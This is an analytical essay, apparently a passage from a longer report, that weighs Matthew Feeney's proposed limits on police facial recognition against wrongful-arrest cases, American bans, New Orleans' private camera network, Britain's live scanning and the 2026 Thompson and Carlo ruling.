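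Jalil Richardson, from North Carolina, spent 33 days in jail there and about 50 more in Jacksonville over the sale of a stolen car. His timecards showed that he had been at work nearly 400 miles away, according to Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him his freedom*. In September, Payne's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) described the wrongful arrest of another man, "Nick", which cost him $45,000.

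Feeney's list does not require police to have evidence besides a match before they arrest someone. Alabama has required this since 2022, when the Legislature's *SB56* barred police from treating a match as the sole basis for an arrest or for probable cause.

Even that rule would probably not have saved Dillon or Richardson, because police also had witnesses. Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case* (2026) reports that prosecutors thought an 85% match and two eyewitness identifications established probable cause against Richardson. The sheriff's office denied that the software was the deciding factor and pointed to the two witnesses.

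The ACLU argues that such identifications are not independent evidence. The software picks an innocent man because he looks like the culprit. Police then place his photograph among others chosen for their resemblance to him, so he is likely to look more like the culprit than anyone else in the line-up. A witness who chooses him repeats the software's mistake. By the ACLU's count, this happened in more than half of the 15 known American cases of wrongful arrest after a false match.

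Indiana has a stricter rule. Police there may not hold a line-up after a match unless other evidence also points to the suspect, according to Counsel Stack's *Use of facial recognition technology* (2026). Detroit accepted a similar restriction in a 2024 settlement, the Royal Examiner reports. In Dillon's case, such a rule would have forced the officer to look for other evidence before he went back to the manager, and the number plate search pointed away from Dillon.

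A general instruction to investigate further is weaker. Jacksonville Beach's written policy already called results "strictly investigative leads", but it did not tell officers what they had to check before applying for a warrant. The ACLU of Minnesota concludes from the records of wrongful arrests that such warnings do not work.

Feeney's other conditions might still have prevented both arrests. Nothing in the accounts suggests that Dillon or Richardson was already wanted for a violent or other serious crime, so neither man's photograph should have been in the database. Both scores were below 95, but that helps only if Feeney's threshold uses the same scale. If a state adopted the rest of his list but let police keep searching mugshots and driving licences, it would lose the database limit, which is the stronger of these protections, and would need a rule like Indiana's. Even Feeney's small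 database would leave some risk, because software could falsely match a man wanted for one robbery to footage of another, and a witness might then pick him out of a line-up.

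## His response to American bans and British live scanning

### San Francisco and Virginia

In May 2019 San Francisco was about to become the first American city to forbid its police and other officials to use facial recognition. Feeney backed the ban as a temporary measure. In the article that FEE republished, he wrote that it made sense to keep the technology away from police until adequate rules existed, and that a ban seemed appropriate "given the current state of affairs". But he questioned whether bans were the best policy.

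By March 2020 Cambridge, Massachusetts, had passed a ban too. Feeney wrote that he did not support a complete ban, but could easily see why officials had turned to one while the technology was outpacing the law. He also mentioned a Senate bill from Cory Booker and Jeff Merkley. It would have stopped federal agencies from using facial recognition, and frozen federal money for state and local systems, until a commission proposed safeguards. Feeney did not say whether he supported the bill, though it followed the same logic as his comments on San Francisco.

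By 2022, Feeney was less sympathetic to bans. Virginia's 2021 law had barred local and campus police from buying or using facial recognition unless the legislature explicitly authorised it. Insurance Journal's *Virginia Lawmakers Approve Relaxing Ban on Facial Recognition Technology* (2022) reports that lawmakers voted to lift the ban eight months after it took effect. Feeney wrote in the Washington Examiner that Virginia's officials had apparently accepted "a false choice" between a ban and unchecked use.

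That was unfair to Virginia, because the replacement law contained many checks. Police needed reasonable suspicion to search for a suspect, although they could also search for victims and witnesses or to identify bodies in a morgue. The law forbade surveillance and monitoring. According to its sponsor, Senator Scott Surovell, police could not cite a match in a warrant application and had to find corroborating evidence first. Several lawmakers said they had always seen the ban as a temporary way to gain time to study the technology. A ban followed by rules is roughly what Feeney had wanted for San Francisco. He could have objected that Virginia's rules did not restrict searches to photographs of wanted and missing people, but his article did not discuss the rules.

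Virginia is also a poor test of a full ban because its 2021 law never applied to the state police, who had their own system for comparing images of unknown people with mugshots.

### The argument for a full ban

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, campaigns for a ban on all government use of facial recognition in the United States and Britain. It argues that even perfectly accurate software would be unacceptable, because governments could use it to identify and track people on a massive scale. Feeney had made nearly the same argument about body cameras. Unlike EFF, he thought lawmakers could prevent that kind of tracking and still let detectives search for a suspect.

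EFF thinks police would not keep to such a compromise. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, cites a Washington Post investigation which found that officers routinely arrested the most likely match without investigating first, even though departments describe a match as a lead. EFF also points to Britain's Police National Database, which holds photographs of many people who were arrested but never charged. The High Court told police in 2012 that they were holding innocent people's biometric details unlawfully, but years later such people's photographs were still in the database.

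Feeney replied to campaigners in 2022 that the potential for mass surveillance "does not warrant outright bans", because police could also use the technology to find missing children and lost adults with dementia, and to identify violent suspects. These examples rebut the view that facial recognition has no good uses, but not EFF's complaint that officers ignore the rules.

His database condition is a partial answer, because it would greatly reduce the number of innocent people careless officers could arrest by mistake. But it works only if police delete everyone else's photographs, and the British example gives some reason to doubt that they would.

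### How police got around the rules in New Orleans

In 2022 the New Orleans city council limited police use of facial recognition to specific violent crimes and required trained examiners at a state facility to oversee it. The following year, officers began receiving live alerts from a private network. According to The Marshall Project's *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move*, residents and businesses had installed 200 cameras with facial recognition on their own property, and these sent video to a nonprofit called Project NOLA. When a camera detected someone on a wanted list, the group's app sent the person's location to officers who had downloaded it.

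The alerts contributed to dozens of arrests. Supporters said the network had helped cause a sharp drop in crime. Danny Engelberg, the city's chief public defender, complained that the safeguards disappeared once a private body ran the system. Shortly before the Washington Post published an investigation in 2025, the police department said it would suspend its use of the system.

The council's rules assumed that police would do the searching, and Feeney's conditions have a similar weakness. His ban on real-time identification would have stopped the alerts only if lawmakers had worded it to cover matches that police receive from others. His database condition might have made little difference, because the network was already looking for people on wanted lists. He asked for public hearings before police adopt the technology, but he proposed no penalty for departments that break the rules and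 no outside body to check compliance.

A full ban would not necessarily have worked better. The Washington Post found in 2024 that police in San Francisco and in Austin, Texas, got around their cities' restrictions by asking other agencies to run searches for them. A ban does have one practical advantage over conditions, because any search breaks it and nobody has to argue about whether a crime was violent enough. But for either kind of law to hold, a city needs to cover searches by other agencies and have someone independent audit the police. The Post's findings are too old to establish which city bans are still in force at the end of 2026.

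### What Feeney said about Britain

British police openly scan crowds with live facial recognition, and by 2026 the government was encouraging them to do more of it. On 26 January, after the Home Secretary announced the national rollout, Feeney, the advocacy manager of Big Brother Watch, said that few developments in British policing had ever threatened civil liberties so seriously. He said police watchlists had included victims and witnesses of crime. He wanted the Home Secretary to halt live facial recognition until a court case against the Metropolitan Police and a government consultation had both ended.

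His statement of 12 February, also published by Big Brother Watch, concerned the British Transport Police's cameras at London stations. He objected that forces were writing their own rules, including who goes on watchlists, and that neither the public nor Parliament had voted on the technology. Eleven days later he commented to the BBC on plans to scan supporters at Everton's match against Manchester United. Big Brother Watch's *Police to scan football fans’ faces in Liverpool using live facial recognition* (2026) quotes him as saying that police should not use the technology until, "at the very bare minimum", a legal framework governed watchlists, methods and locations.

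He was right that police policy, rather than a dedicated statute, governed live scanning, but he went too far when he called the technology "unregulated" in the February statement. In 2020, in a case that Ed Bridges brought against South Wales Police, the Court of Appeal held that the force's use of live facial recognition had breached privacy, data protection and equality law. Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) describes the technology more exactly, as one that has spread without specific legislation.

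Feeney made his remark about victims in the past tense and did not say which forces he meant. According to Big Brother Watch, the Metropolitan Police removed "victims" as a broad watchlist category in September 2024, along with people at "risk of harm" and "associates" of others on the list. In 2016 Feeney had approved of searches for crime victims, and his 2019 exception for missing people covered some victims too, but he had never accepted scanning everyone else in the street to find them.

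### Arrests and the Croydon pilot

Ministers and police chiefs defend live scanning mainly by pointing to the people it catches. The Home Office credited facial recognition with 1,300 arrests by the Metropolitan Police in two years, including arrests of rapists and domestic abusers, in *Government pledges to ramp up facial recognition and biometrics* (2025). Police also found more than 100 registered sex offenders breaching their conditions. Mark Rowley, the Metropolitan Police Commissioner, argued in Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) that policing will fail unless police are allowed to use technology to keep pace with criminals.

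The most detailed figures come from Croydon, in south London, where police mounted cameras on lampposts and other street structures between October 2025 and March 2026. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). That is about one arrest for every 2,700 people. The suspects included people wanted for rape, kidnap and sexual assault. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that overall crime in the area was 10.5% lower than in the previous year and that offences linked to violence against women and girls fell by 21%.

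An arrest count cannot show how many of these people police would have caught anyway, perhaps at home or at their next court date, or how many were convicted. It also leaves out what the officers who staffed the pilot could have achieved by spending the same hours elsewhere.

The fall in crime is potentially better evidence, but the Home Office compares Croydon only with its own past. If crime had fallen by 9% over the same months in a similar district without cameras, most of Croydon's improvement would probably have had another cause. Even if the difference between the two districts were larger, it might be partly due to the officers who stood near the cameras to respond to alerts. To separate the effect of the officers from that of the cameras, police would need to compare Croydon with a similar area that had the extra officers but no facial recognition.

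The type of offence also matters, because Feeney would limit even retrospective searches to people wanted for violent or other serious crimes. In *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, London Assembly member Zoë Garbett (2026) concluded that police mainly use live scanning to make arrests for theft. Garbett also reported that children were on watchlists and that police were not using live scanning to find missing people. The Home Office gives examples of serious offences from Croydon but no breakdown of the 173 arrests.

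Police use the technology to look for some people who are not wanted. The Home Office reports that officers at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival used it to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching court orders or notification requirements. The government regards such checks as a way to supervise dangerous people. Under Feeney's rules, the other 79 would have been in the database only if they had outstanding warrants for serious crimes.

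The government can also point to public opinion. In research it published in December 2025, 88% of people thought it at least sometimes acceptable for police to use live facial recognition to find suspects, and 97% said the same of retrospective searches. But "at least sometimes" covers a wide range of views, including that of Feeney, who would accept some retrospective searches.

### The ruling in the Thompson and Carlo case

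The court case Feeney mentioned in January arose from a mistake in February 2024, when a live facial recognition camera near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, with an image of his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers questioned Thompson and threatened to arrest him when he would not give his fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, then challenged the Metropolitan Police's policy in the High Court.

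They argued that the policy gave officers too much discretion over where to use live facial recognition and whom to look for. The European Convention on Human Rights requires interference with privacy, free expression and assembly to be "in accordance with the law", and they argued that a policy allowing so much discretion did not meet that requirement. They did not argue that live facial recognition was unlawful in itself.

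The judges dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. In the High Court's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), a summary of the judgment, they explain that the policy allows live scanning in only three situations:

- at crime hotspots, and at hotspots for missing people;
- in protective security operations, such as those at major events;
- where specific intelligence suggests that somebody the police are seeking will be at a particular place.

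The policy also sets criteria for watchlists and requires senior officers to authorise deployments. The court held that these limits prevented arbitrary decisions and remedied the faults the Court of Appeal had found in South Wales. It rejected the claimants' argument that the policy let police deploy cameras wherever there were crowds, because police choose hotspots using crime data, intelligence and operational experience rather than the number of passers-by.

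The ruling weakens any suggestion that London's police can scan whomever they like. It does not affect Feeney's complaint about Parliament, because the police themselves wrote the rules that the judges approved. In February he had also called scanning at stations "disproportionate". The court did not decide whether the Metropolitan Police's policy was proportionate, because the claimants had not raised the point. It also expressly declined to judge the merits of facial recognition as a policing tool. Police stopped Thompson before the September 2024 policy that the court examined.

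The judges gave weight to a requirement that officers consider, before each deployment, whether it might deter people from demonstrating. They excluded or gave no weight to much of Carlo's evidence, which they regarded as an advocate's opinion. The case therefore added little evidence on whether scanning keeps people away from protests.

According to the law firm CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*, the court indicated that a discrimination claim backed by proper evidence might still succeed. Tech Policy Press contrasts the judges' refusal to consider hypothetical questions with the Court of Appeal's broader approach in 2020, which covered matters such as racial bias and the consequences of police keeping innocent people's data.

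On the day of the ruling, Thompson said in a statement published by Big Brother Watch that he would appeal, and the group began raising money for the appeal. Neither appears to have announced a result since. The Metropolitan Police had separately paid Thompson a settlement.

### The government's planned law

The consultation opened on 4 December 2025 and closed on 12 February 2026, the day Feeney made his statement about the stations. The government did not respond until 4 November. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) promised a statutory framework and an independent oversight body. Police would have to use independently tested software and follow a legal code of practice. If a force broke the rules, the new body could in extreme cases ask a court for an injunction to stop that force from using the technology.

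These plans would meet several of Feeney's objections. Parliament would at last vote, and police forces would no longer write all their own rules. The proposed test for deployments is less reassuring. The Home Office says police would use facial recognition only when officers believe that wanted people "could be present in an area", but that is nearly always true in central London. Much depends on how the law defines a proportionate deployment, which the government has not yet said.

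William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, raised this gap and others. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he welcomed the plans but asked how the government would measure necessity and proportionality, and whether the oversight body would have enough resources. He had also seen practices differ between forces, which supports Feeney's point about leaving each of them to make its own rules.

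According to Statewatch, a civil liberties group, the government promised in the King's Speech to put the framework in its Police Reform Bill. Ministers had not introduced the bill in Parliament when Webster commented on 17 November. On 25 November the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026) announced that MPs would examine whether new police technologies deliver their intended benefits. The inquiry might produce the comparison missing from Croydon.

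Police kept scanning faces while they waited for the law. The Metropolitan Police planned to have cameras on street fixtures in the West End by the end of 2026, and the government paid £11 million to triple the number of live facial recognition vans. In September the Home Secretary called on police chiefs to use facial recognition at protests, the use that had most worried Feeney in 2019. Big Brother Watch published a response.

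### Whether his view changed

Feeney's opposition to British camera vans is consistent with his 2019 list, which ruled out real-time identification. The list also required public comment, a precedent for his demand for a vote in Parliament.

His tone did change. In 2022 he was trying to persuade opponents of facial recognition that it had good uses. Four years later he called the planned British network "better suited for an authoritarian state than a liberal democracy" and mentioned no benefits in his statements. This is probably partly because a campaign group's press statement has little room for qualifications. He was also responding to cameras already in use, whereas in 2019 he had mostly been warning about what American police might do.

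Taken literally, his British demands were milder than his American rule. In January he asked for a halt until the case and the consultation were over, and in February until a legal framework existed. Live scanning could resume under either demand, but not under the 2019 list. The words "at the very bare minimum" suggest he might have asked for more, so the demands do not prove that he had softened his position.

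They may simply reflect his employer's position. Carlo said that live facial recognition should be "reserved for the most serious cases", an exception that Feeney's American articles never made. Big Brother Watch has also campaigned alongside organisations that want to go further than he did. In August 2026 it joined EFF and six other groups in a letter asking Nottinghamshire Police to abandon plans for live scanning (Collings, 2026, *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police*). Feeney is not responsible for EFF's wish to ban every government use of facial recognition, or for what Big Brother Watch has said since he last spoke for it.

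None of his three statements in 2026 dealt with retrospective searches, so they are not evidence that he had stopped accepting those searches under strict conditions. A clear law from Parliament on watchlists and locations could meet his February request, but his 2019 rule would still forbid the vans.
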